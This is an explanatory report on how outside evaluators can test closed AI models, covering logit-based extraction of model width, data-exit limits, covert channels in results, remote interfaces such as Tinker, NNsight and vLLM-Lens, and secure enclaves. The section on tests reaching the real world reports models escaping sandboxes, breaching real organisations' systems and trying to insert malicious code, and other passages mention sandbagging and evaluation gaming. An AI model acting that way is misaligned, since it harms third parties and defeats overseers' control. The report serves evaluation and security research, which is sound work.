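
Each side needs something that the other wants to hide. The evaluator needs access to model internals, such as activations. The developer needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits, and the simplest way to get it is to watch everything the evaluator does, which also reveals the test questions.

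Deeper access exposes more of the evaluator's material to the developer. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model through the developer's service has to hand over good answers along with the questions. An evaluator who trains a probe for deception has to supply the examples that define deception, and the developer could use those examples to train a later model that the probe doesn't catch.

Evaluators may also miss things if they keep their methods secret from the developer. After the organisation now called METR audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped it find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach. This objection is serious because better elicitation can change a result so much. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give evaluators more access and information, and that it may be worth rediscovering some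 of what the developer already knows to stay independent. That seems right for an evaluator with several months, but one with a single week doesn't have time to rediscover much.

At present, the developer's secrets are usually better protected than the evaluator's. Most outside evaluations are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed legal requirement could reverse this imbalance and leave the model insecure.

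### How logits reveal a model's size

Evaluators might hope to avoid these problems by asking for a little more than the answers, such as the logits. But logits reveal more than they seem to. The last step in a language model multiplies a list of $d$ activations, $h$, by a matrix of weights, $W$, to produce one logit for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$z = W h$$

The model's width, $d$, is usually much smaller than its vocabulary size, $V$. The largest original LLaMA model had a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000. Since only $d$ numbers go into this step, the $V$ numbers that come out can't all vary independently.

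Suppose a model had a width of 2 and a vocabulary of 5. Each prompt would produce a list of five logits, but every list would be some mixture of the same two lists, the columns of $W$. Anyone who collected three of them would find that the third was a combination of the other two. The number of lists that are not combinations of the others is called the rank. As someone collects lists $z_1, \dots, z_n$ from different prompts, the rank normally rises until it reaches the width and then stops:

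$$\operatorname{rank}(z_1, \dots, z_n) = \min(n, d)$$

An outsider can therefore measure the width of a model without seeing any of its weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to several of OpenAI's models, with the company's permission. Two older models, Ada and Babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. For less than $20 they also recovered the final layer of both, up to an unknown linear transformation. They measured the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $200 and $800 and confirmed the numbers with OpenAI. They estimated that recovering the final layers of these two would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't do it.

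OpenAI's service gave customers the probabilities of only a few likely tokens, and separately let them raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Each feature had legitimate uses, but together they let the researchers work out the logits that the service didn't show. OpenAI and Google later restricted using the two together. In a post with the same title, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers say that these restrictions make the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic's customers couldn't adjust token scores, so its models weren't vulnerable to this attack.

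The attack falls far short of stealing a whole model. The final layer of the largest LLaMA has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total, and Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack beyond that layer, because the earlier steps aren't linear. The attack mainly reveals information about the model's design.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness at about the same time. They estimated the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096, although OpenAI had asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish their figure. They also found that the leak can be useful, because a full set of logits can identify the model that produced it and logits can reveal certain kinds of update. An evaluator might use this to check whether customers are getting the model it tested, which the Volkswagen comparison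 gives reason to doubt.

Developers who hide the logits therefore remove a possible check on themselves, as well as a more efficient way to measure results. Bucknall and colleagues think legal agreements could plausibly address this leak. That seems reasonable for evaluators, who are identifiable and have reputations to protect, even if it wouldn't work for anonymous customers.

### Why the analysis should stay beside the model

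Raw activations reveal a model's design even more directly. The length of one layer's activation vector is the model's width, and an evaluator who receives activations from every layer can count the layers. But the volume of data is a harder problem.

Consider an invented model with a trillion weights of one byte each. The file takes up a trillion bytes, or one terabyte (TB). If the model has 60 layers with a width of 8,000, and the evaluator saves one list of activations from each layer at two bytes per number, each token produces

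$$60 \times 8{,}000 \times 2 = 960{,}000 \text{ bytes} = 0.96 \text{ MB}$$

An evaluator might run 10,000 transcripts of 500 tokens each, or five million tokens. The activations would come to

$$5{,}000{,}000 \times 0.96 \text{ MB} = 4.8 \text{ TB}$$

which is nearly five times the size of the model. A linear probe trained on one of the layers needs only 8,000 coefficients and a constant, or about 16 kilobytes (kB).

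| Data | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Activations from all 60 layers, five million tokens | 4.8 TB |
| The model's weights | 1 TB |
| Activations from one layer, five million tokens | 80 GB |
| A sparse autoencoder with 100,000 features, for one layer | 3.2 GB |
| A probe for one layer | 16 kB |

These sizes matter because weights are hard to steal through a slow connection. Tlaie and Farrell recommend isolated networks and limits on bandwidth, which slow a large theft and make it easier to detect. If only one gigabyte (GB) a day could leave the network, copying the weights would take 1,000 days, or 500 if a thief could compress them to perhaps half their size. Copying the probe would use less than a fifty-thousandth of one day's limit.

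The protection disappears if the evaluator has to copy the activations to its own machines, because the developer would need to let out 4.8 TB, almost five times the size of the weights. The analysis should therefore run beside the model, on machines that the evaluator can use remotely, and only the results should leave. The evaluator can store the activations on those machines, train probes on them, and run steering experiments.

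A fine-tuned copy is as large as the original model and nearly as valuable to a thief, so it should also stay where it is, but evaluators can export its test scores. Gradients should stay too, since one gradient for this model would contain a trillion numbers.

This arrangement is less convenient for interpretability researchers, who often don't know what they are looking for until they have explored the data. They can still explore it remotely, but they need space to store activations and permission to run new code without negotiating each time. A large sparse autoencoder wouldn't fit within a one-gigabyte limit, but the evaluator could leave it beside the model too and take away only the findings.

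Letting evaluators run code close to the model could also create new leaks. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker on the same server as a language model could recover the sizes of all its hidden layers. The arrangement also brings back the evaluator's problem of keeping test questions and analysis code private, because they now sit on machines that the developer may control. Bucknall and colleagues criticize proposals for white-box access on the developer's own servers for this reason. Secure enclaves, which can hide data from a machine's operator, are one possible solution.

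### Secrets that fit in a few bytes

A limit on outgoing data protects the weights because they are so large, but it does little to protect small secrets. OpenAI wanted to keep the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo private, and that number fits in two bytes. Even a probe exported in good faith reveals the model's width, since it has one coefficient for each activation. A working jailbreak might be one sentence. The 16 kB that a probe takes up could instead hold about 2,700 words of English, enough to describe a training method in some detail.

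Some of these secrets are worth a lot of money. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements, including architectural ones, halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A company that learned eight months' worth of a rival's improvements could train an equally good model with roughly half the computing, which might save $50 million on a $100 million training run. Learning only the model's width would save far less, so a leak's value has little to do with how much information it contains.

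Someone therefore has to check what the results contain as well as how large they are. That is harder than it sounds. Suppose an evaluation may return only 500 scores, each a whole percentage from 0 to 100. There are 101 possible values, so the scores can carry at most

$$\frac{500 \times \log_2 101}{8} \approx 416 \text{ bytes}$$

A list of scores is too small to leak a model's weights but large enough to leak a jailbreak or a password. A malicious program could encode either in the scores without a reader noticing anything odd. To rule this out, the developer would have to examine the program that produced the scores, which again conflicts with the evaluator's wish to keep its methods private.

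Tlaie and Farrell suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can learn much about any single record in the underlying data. It works well for protecting private information in training examples. It is less useful for hiding the architecture, which stays the same whichever examples the evaluator uses. The noise can also spoil the evaluator's measurements.

Even a legitimate evaluation can produce sensitive findings. A report that a model's safeguards fail against a certain kind of request gives the developer information needed to fix them, but an attacker could use the same information to get around them. Hurel and colleagues therefore rate the risk of accidental exposure as high for test data and results, even though these contain no model weights. There is a separate dispute over how much of such a report should be public.

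### When a test reaches the real world

The RUSI taskforce focused on harm that people cause or enable and mostly set aside what a model might do by itself, which now looks like a significant gap. On 21 July 2026, two months after the taskforce's report, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

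The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs from its own cybersecurity evaluations. It found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. According to figures quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), this happened in six runs, four of which affected the same organisation, and the earliest was in April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

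Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes these tests' unintended internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, Irregular. The instructions described each exercise as a simulation without internet access, according to Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026), so the models had some reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. But the instructions can't fully explain what the models did, because Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026) reports that each model behaved differently once evidence emerged that the targets were real.

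Here the models may have behaved worse because they believed they were being tested, whereas evaluators usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test.

A few days after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident. It ran a hacking evaluation 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers switched off. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

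AISI deliberately tested the models with internet access and without the filters against cyber misuse, according to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026). In its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), AISI says that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had gone on from 25 to 28 July.

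The rates of about 8% of AISI's runs and one in 23,500 of Anthropic's aren't comparable. AISI counted failed attempts during a single evaluation with the internet available, while Anthropic reported successful intrusions across a huge variety of runs. Neither figure measures how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

AISI urged caution in interpreting its incident. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that neither model was on sale in the configuration AISI tested. This should reassure customers more than evaluators, because conditions such as good tools and no filters make a hacking test informative but also make an accident more serious.

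Keeping the whole evaluation in an isolated environment, and letting out only small results, would help with both this problem and theft. It wouldn't solve this problem completely, because OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and some tests need the web to be realistic. Evaluators can sometimes use saved copies of websites instead, but an agent may then fail because a page is missing, which makes a low score harder to interpret.

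When a test does need isolation, the developer and evaluator should agree on who is responsible for cutting the internet connection. That person should check from inside the environment that the internet can't be reached, and not rely on telling the model that it has no access.

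## Remote interfaces for fine-tuning and internals

If a model has to stay on the developer's servers, evaluators need a way to work on it remotely. Customers already send prompts through an API, an interface that lets one program use another over the internet. Charnock and colleagues suggest offering some grey-box and white-box techniques through APIs too. Much of the technology exists. Companies sell remote fine-tuning, and researchers have built remote access to activations, though mostly for open-weight models.

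### Fine-tuning as a service

To fine-tune a closed model, a customer usually goes through four steps:

1. Write a file of example conversations, each with a prompt and the desired answer, and upload it.
2. Choose a few settings, such as how many times to go through the examples.
3. Wait while the provider checks the file for forbidden content and trains a copy of the model, or a small add-on to it.
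4. Query the result through a private endpoint, an address that works only for that customer's account.

This is enough for some valuable tests. The test that exposed Cedar in the sandbagging game would work, since it doesn't require seeing weights or gradients. Evaluators could also compare how quickly scores rise with more examples. Tlaie and Farrell suggest measuring a model's safety before and after fine-tuning, to see whether adapting it to a new task weakens its safeguards. The ordinary commercial service is the right one for that test, since customers will use it too.

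Simulating an attacker who has the weights is much harder. The provider chooses the loss function, which normally rewards the model for reproducing the example answers. Some services also offer reinforcement learning, but with the provider's algorithm. The evaluator can't train only certain layers or write a loss that depends on the model's activations. An attacker with the weights could do all of this, so a model that resists harmful fine-tuning through the commercial service might still be vulnerable to the attacker.

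The content checks are a more immediate problem. To test whether training could make a model good at hacking, an evaluator has to train it on hacking data, which the provider's filter may reject. The provider can fix this by exempting the evaluator's account, much as developers already switch off their classifiers for some tests.

It would be worse if the provider dropped the forbidden examples and trained on the rest without telling the evaluator, who might then conclude that the model couldn't learn the task. As a precaution, the evaluator could end the sensitive answers with one made-up word and the harmless answers with another. If the trained model never produces the first word, even on sensitive prompts, it probably wasn't trained on those examples.

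### Tinker

Tinker, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, gives users much more control. Users write the training program and run it on their own computer, and the program calls Tinker for each step that needs the model. One function runs examples through the model and computes the gradient, and another uses the gradient to update the weights. Other functions sample answers and save the model's progress.

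For reinforcement learning, the evaluator can sample answers through Tinker, score them on its own computers and send back the ones to reward. This keeps the grading program private, although Tinker's servers still process the questions and answers.

Evaluators can even use a loss function that Tinker has never seen. The server first returns the log-probability $\ell_i$ that the model gives to each chosen token. The evaluator's program computes the loss $L$ from these and works out how much it would change with each one. It sends back only those rates of change, $c_i$, and the server computes

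$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_i c_i \, \nabla_\theta \ell_i, \qquad c_i = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_i}$$

This is the chain rule from calculus, and it gives the server the correct gradient without the formula for $L$.

Suppose an evaluator wants a model to give the same correct one-token answer whether or not the question looks like part of a test. A suitable loss is $(\ell_{\text{test}} - \ell_{\text{real}})^2$, where the two terms are the answer's log-probabilities on the test version and the other version. If these are −3 and −1, or about 5% and 37%, the loss is 4, and the evaluator sends back the gradients −4 and 4. The next training step makes the answer more likely on the test version and less likely on the other.

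In Tinker, the loss can use only the token probabilities that the server returns. Because the server doesn't return activations, an evaluator can't penalise the model for an activation pattern that a probe associates with deception.

Tinker also doesn't change all the weights. It uses LoRA, a method that freezes each large matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds:

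$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 8,000 by 8,000, it has 64 million weights. With an inner dimension of 32, $B$ and $A$ together have 512,000, or 0.8% as many. Many users can therefore share one copy of the original model, each with their own small add-on. Being limited to a small add-on probably matters little when a few demonstrations are enough to unlock an ability. It matters more for simulating an attacker with a large budget and a lot of data, because the add-on can hold only a limited amount of new information.

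This design appeals to developers worried about security because users send data and numbers, never a program to run on the machine that holds the weights.

### NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

Experiments on activations are harder to reduce to a few fixed functions, because researchers keep inventing new kinds of experiment. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a more flexible system. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a Python package, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service with funding from the US National Science Foundation, runs them on models it hosts.

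In one example, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three of the numbers inside layer 16 to 10. The model then continues with "lie". NNsight turns the researcher's code into an intervention graph, which lists the operations and where each one connects to the model:

1. Take the numbers that enter a certain part of layer 16.
2. Set numbers 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10 for the last token.
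3. Let the rest of the model run with the altered numbers.
4. Save the output.

The researcher's computer sends this graph to NDIF, which runs the graph's operations between the model's own and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving. The graph can't contain loops. For example, a researcher can't use a reading from layer 20 to change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 5 has already run by then.

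NDIF accepts only operations on a permitted list and doesn't let users touch the weights directly. Many researchers share one copy of each model, and these restrictions are mainly meant to keep one person's experiment from interfering with another's. Anthropic's earlier internal system, Garçon, let researchers run any code they liked. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that this made sharing a model unsafe, so each user needed a separate copy, which is expensive.

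Running the experiment on the server that hosts the model also greatly reduces network traffic. Petals, an older system for sharing large models, sends activations to the user's computer for editing and then receives them back. NDIF was about as fast as Petals for ordinary use and much faster for experiments that change activations. A researcher can also do the analysis on the server and download only a single number, which helps a developer limit what leaves its network.

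A list of permitted operations wouldn't be enough to protect a closed model, though. Many parts of a model simply multiply their input by a matrix of weights, $W$. If a user can set the input of such a part and read its output, the user can choose an input $e_j$ that is 1 in position $j$ and 0 everywhere else. The output is then

$$W e_j = \text{column } j \text{ of } W$$

The user could set a different $e_j$ at each of 8,000 tokens and copy an entire 8,000 by 8,000 matrix in one run, using only harmless-looking operations. This doesn't matter for NDIF, since its models' weights are already public. A company with secret weights would also have to limit how much data each experiment returns, or restrict where users can write and read.

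Versions of NNsight released since the paper run the researcher's Python code directly, in a thread that pauses until the model reaches the layer the code needs. This lets researchers use ordinary Python conditions and loops, but a program would be harder for a developer to check than a list of simple operations. When an experiment runs remotely, anything the code prints also goes back to the user, so the developer would have to control printed text as well as saved results.

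### vLLM-Lens

Companies generally run models on software built for speed, which often lacks functions that researchers want. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) reports that the standard package of vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, didn't support reading or changing activations. vLLM's developers have described a workaround for reading them. vLLM can already pass activations to a draft model, a small model that speeds up some larger models by guessing their next tokens. The workaround supplies a dummy draft model that only stores the activations.

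*vLLM-Lens*, an open-source plug-in that Alan Cooney developed and the UK AI Security Institute published, can read a model's activations and steer its behavior. An evaluator sends an ordinary prompt and specifies which layers to read or which vectors to apply. The plug-in attaches hooks, small pieces of code that run each time the model reaches a chosen layer.

The hard part is that vLLM processes tokens from many requests together, so the hook must work out which activations belong to which request. Suppose three requests have 5, 3 and 4 tokens, and only the sender of the second wants activations. vLLM records where each request begins and ends, so the hook can identify tokens 6 to 8 as the second request's and copy only their activations. It moves the copies from the graphics processor to ordinary memory and compresses them, and the plug-in sends them back with the answer. To steer the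 second request, the hook finds its tokens in the same way and adds a vector to their activations, without changing the other requests.

The developers' post on *vLLM-Lens* reports that, when generating 1,000 answers and saving one layer's activations, the tool was 8 times as fast as a standard research library and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens, another popular tool. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without hooks. The developers had tuned vLLM-Lens on the same computers they used for the comparison, and they expected a new version of NNsight to match it on a single processor. vLLM-Lens also works on very large models, which is probably the more important result. Running three lie-detection probes on 371 samples from Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion weights, took under five minutes on four machines.

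Speed comparisons depend heavily on the set-up. To run quickly, vLLM normally records the instructions it sends to the graphics processor and replays them for each token. vLLM-Lens turns the recording off because its hooks don't run during a replay. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, found that one workload then took 1.57 seconds instead of 0.45. Almost all of the slowdown came from turning off the recording rather than from the hooks. They suggest keeping the recording for layers without hooks, which nobody had yet done.

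vLLM-Lens is a research tool, not a way to let strangers study a secret model. It returns raw activations, which can reveal a model's architecture, and it has no rules about who may ask for what. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has added such controls and run the tool inside secure enclaves. The tool also handles only the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to.

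The table shows which tests each of these interfaces supports.

| Test | Commercial fine-tuning | Tinker | NNsight with NDIF | vLLM-Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on a few good answers | Yes, if the data passes the checks | Yes | Add-ons only | No |
| Fine-tune with the evaluator's own loss | No | Yes, using token probabilities | Add-ons only | No |
| Read activations with a probe | No | No | Yes | Yes |
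| Steer the model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Use gradients to search for prompts | No | No | Yes | No |

### What is available for closed models

In 2026 an evaluator can do everything in the table on a strong open-weight model. NDIF offers free access to Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models, and anyone with enough computing power can run vLLM-Lens on newer ones. In practice, public weights alone don't give researchers this access. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61% of those published since February 2023 used small, weak models, even though much better open ones existed. Model size can also affect the results. According to the vLLM-Lens post, Read and colleagues found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5 and evaluation gaming in GLM-5, another very large open model, but not in smaller models.

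For closed models, companies mainly sell fine-tuning, the first column of the table. By 2025 OpenAI and Google sold it for some of their models, and Amazon sold it for an older Claude model. Providers often don't offer fine-tuning for their newest and most capable models, and they frequently change which models they offer it for, so an evaluator can't assume it will be available for the model they are most worried about. NDIF and vLLM-Lens both need someone to load the weights, which only the developer can do for a closed model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say it would be technically feasible for companies to adopt their system, NDIF, while keeping the weights secret, and they encourage companies to do so.

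Developers sometimes give selected evaluators more access than customers get. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that METR, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have had privileged access, but that the level varies and access to internals remains heavily restricted. This fits what Charnock and colleagues found in January. Some access may be confidential, but no leading developer has clearly said in public that it lets outside evaluators read activations from its best model through a remote interface. The best-documented examples of outsiders fine-tuning closed models come from services that any customer could buy.

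### Problems with working remotely

Developers can reasonably object that each new method takes engineering work. They often run models on private software, so they can't just install vLLM-Lens, and someone has to update the hooks whenever that software changes. Charnock and colleagues add that the safeguards take staff time, and that a company may have nobody with the right experience to spare. They suggest adopting common standards, so that developers and evaluators spend less time negotiating, and having one staff member coordinate each evaluation.

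The companies need many of the same functions themselves, which weakens this objection. Anthropic built Garçon by 2021 and has published steering experiments on its recent models. Much of the remaining work is making such tools safe for outsiders to use. The NNsight approach also helps, because an evaluator can combine permitted operations into a new experiment without asking the developer to build anything. Tinker's smaller set of functions is easier to secure, but an evaluator who needs another function has to wait for the developer to add it.

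A remote interface also leaves the mutual privacy problem unsolved, because the developer's servers receive every request, including the list of layers the evaluator wants to read. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* notes that API providers can monitor use, moderate misuse and withdraw access. These powers are useful against criminals, but a developer could also use them to end an evaluation that was going badly.

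The evaluator also can't be sure which model is behind a private endpoint. A developer could load an earlier snapshot or a compressed version, deliberately or by mistake. Access to activations doesn't solve the problem, because the activations come from whatever model the developer has loaded.

After the release, the evaluator can send the same prompts to the endpoint and to the public product and compare the token probabilities, if the developer provides them for both. Large differences would show that something had changed. Small ones are harder to interpret, because the same model can give slightly different numbers on different hardware. Before the release there is no public product to compare with, so the evaluator has to trust the developer about which model the endpoint is running, unless the hardware can prove which weights it has loaded.

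## Running evaluations in secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the computer's operator can't read. A developer can send its model's weights to the enclave, and an evaluator can send its tests. The enclave then runs an evaluation that both have approved and releases only the results. The hardware also identifies the software that ran, so both sides can check that it was the approved evaluation without having to trust each other.

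Cloud companies already rent out enclaves, mostly to customers who want to hide their data from the cloud company. An evaluation is harder to arrange because the developer and the evaluator also want to hide things from each other.

### How an enclave works

An enclave's protection starts with the chip. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to derive a private signing key. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in main memory. An administrator who copies that memory gets scrambled data, and the key disappears when the enclave stops. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), the hardware also disables debugging tools, because an administrator could use them to watch or alter the program.

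Encrypted memory is no help if the software inside the enclave sends the secrets to someone. The users therefore need to know exactly what that software is. As the enclave starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before running it. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a completely different number. The hashes go into a running measurement:

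$$m_k = H(m_{k-1} \,\|\, H(\text{layer}_k))$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two numbers end to end. The final measurement depends on every layer, from the firmware and operating system up to the program that will run the evaluation.

In the next step, attestation, the chip signs a report containing the measurement, and anyone can use the manufacturer's certificates to check that the signature came from a genuine chip. Each user also sends a random number that the report must include, so nobody can reuse an old report. For users to know what measurement to expect, the software's source code must be public and compile to the same file every time. They can then build it and compute the measurement themselves, or rely on someone else who has. Otherwise, users learn only that some fixed program is running, not what it does.

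Once the report has passed these checks, the developer can send its weights and the evaluator can send its tests. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to ensure that only the enclave can open them. The enclave creates a pair of keys when it starts, keeps the private key in its encrypted memory, and puts the public key in the signed report. The developer encrypts the weights with a new secret key and uses the enclave's public key to send that secret key safely. The evaluator does the same with its tests. If someone had replaced the software, the measurement would be different and neither party would send anything.

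Running a large model usually requires a second enclave, on a graphics processor (GPU). Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a protected mode with its own attestation. The main processor decrypts the weights inside its enclave, then re-encrypts them and sends them to the GPU, which decrypts them and runs the model.

When the evaluation ends, the software releases the results to the recipients the parties agreed on, and the enclave shuts down. The hardware can't check results for secrets, so both parties have to approve the code beforehand.

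Whoever launches the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power. A developer could therefore end an evaluation early, but it would find it hard to know that the evaluation was going badly without seeing the tests or answers.

| Party | What it can verify | What it must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Only the approved software can decrypt the weights | The chip makers, and its own review of what the software can release |
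| Evaluator | Only the approved software can decrypt the tests, and the results came from that software | The chip makers, its review of the software, and the developer's account of which model the weights belong to |
| Regulator or member of the public | A result came from particular weights and tests, if the parties publish the signed report | The chip makers, and the evaluator's choice of tests |

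### Two early prototypes

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for working with other people's private data, tried the idea with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They used public substitutes for the secret material, with GPT-2, an old model, in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's tests.

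The pilot mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The person writing the evaluation could see the model's full architecture, which a developer with a secret model would want to hide.

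The following year, Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a different aim, to let outsiders check that an audit result was genuine. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in an Amazon enclave that couldn't use a GPU and had so little memory that they had to compress the weights to four bits each. They sent the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language, and compared the enclave with ordinary machines.

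| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of cores without one, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. It cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give this ratio as 21.7 in their abstract, but by their figures 21.7 is the ratio for a processor without an enclave. Generating 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. Most of this overhead comes from not using a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version with a protected GPU could reduce it to about five times.

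Because the compressed model wasn't the original, their design allows an enclave to do the compression itself and sign a record linking the hashes of the two models. This proves where the compressed model came from, but not that the two behave alike. The compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on general knowledge than the uncompressed model on the GPU, partly because it had a shorter context (the amount of text it could take in at once).

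### The Gemini pilot

Google DeepMind went further in August 2026, using a closed model and tests that were actually secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that outsiders tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. Google couldn't see the model's responses either, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The parties submitted and approved their code through PySyft, which is OpenMined's software.

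There were two evaluations. AVERI, a nonprofit that studies how to audit AI, used prompts that the benchmarking consortium MLCommons had held in reserve and never shown to any model. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to see whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

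The technical report by Trask and colleagues contains no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method but not about Gemini's safety. The report's figure for the enclave's overhead, less than 5%, comes from NVIDIA in 2023 and was not measured during the pilot.

The evaluators worked only with prompts and responses. They didn't read activations, steer the model or fine-tune it, so this was black-box access with better privacy. An ordinary API would also have kept Google's weights private, but the enclave protected the evaluators' prompts as well.

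That protection had gaps, because Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and provided the service that signed and checked the attestation reports. Google's engineers decided that running Gemini on only open-source components would take too much work, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code. AVERI knew this when it accepted the set-up. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy because each build uses private signing keys. An evaluator who thought Google might deliberately try to read its prompts would have good reason to ask for stronger protection.

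The pilot is much more reassuring about accidental leaks, because prompts that never appear in an ordinary log can't get into training data from that log. This protection is useful, since Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. They report that the main obstacle was again human work, this time on legal agreements and code review, rather than the cost of computing.

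### Access to internals

Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank that ran vLLM-Lens inside enclaves, has designed a system for deeper access. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes the system, which combines enclaves with an instrumentation interface and a controlled exit for data. The interface is a standard set of operations that give evaluators information about a model's internals without revealing the raw weights. The controlled exit limits how much of the model anyone could extract through the results.

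McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil provided the enclaves, list four kinds of analysis in the design:

- recording activations
- steering
- computing gradients with respect to the prompt
- studying which experts the model uses (many large models send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, which engineers call experts)

This would cover most of the methods researchers have used to study evaluation awareness. The list omits fine-tuning, which is a serious gap if an evaluator suspects sandbagging.

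The design has three deployment arrangements that distribute trust differently between the parties, so that more developers might agree to take part. It treats the underlying enclave technology as ready for production, but the instrumentation layer as still to be built and tested. Pour Demain has since demonstrated its access controls with vLLM-Lens, which supports only the first two kinds of analysis, so the demonstration covers about half of the planned interface.

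Pour Demain tested the enclave's speed on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, using eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave adds 33–38% overhead with the hooks attached, and their detailed results give 33.4% for GLM-5.1. They also timed one workload in three configurations to break down the overhead. In the table, "recording" means CUDA Graphs, the replay feature that vLLM-Lens has to turn off.

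| Configuration | Without an enclave | With an enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on, no hooks | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recording off, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Recording off, vLLM-Lens hooks | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Turning off the recording raised the enclave's overhead to 33.1% even without hooks, so the hooks account for only a few percentage points. For GLM-5.1, the overhead with the recording on was 6.7%.

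The recording matters so much because an enclave slows communication between the main processor and the GPU while barely affecting the GPU's own calculations. The GPU can't read the main processor's encrypted memory directly, so every instruction and piece of data has to pass through a shared staging area in encrypted form before the GPU decrypts it. With the recording on, the main processor can start all the work for a token with a single instruction, instead of sending hundreds of separate instructions that are each delayed by this process.

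Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured this cost on a newer GPU, the B300. Sending one instruction took 7.4 microseconds normally and 26 in an enclave. If a token needed 1,000 instructions, the extra time could be as much as

$$1{,}000 \times (26 - 7.4) = 18{,}600 \text{ microseconds}$$

or nearly a fiftieth of a second per token. With one instruction it would be about 19 microseconds, which nobody would notice.

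The percentages can give the wrong impression of how much inspection slows a model down. In the table, running vLLM-Lens in an enclave took almost five times as long as running the model normally outside one (2.168 seconds against 0.445), mostly because the recording was off. An evaluator can probably tolerate the slowdown, since it processes far less text than a company serving millions of customers.

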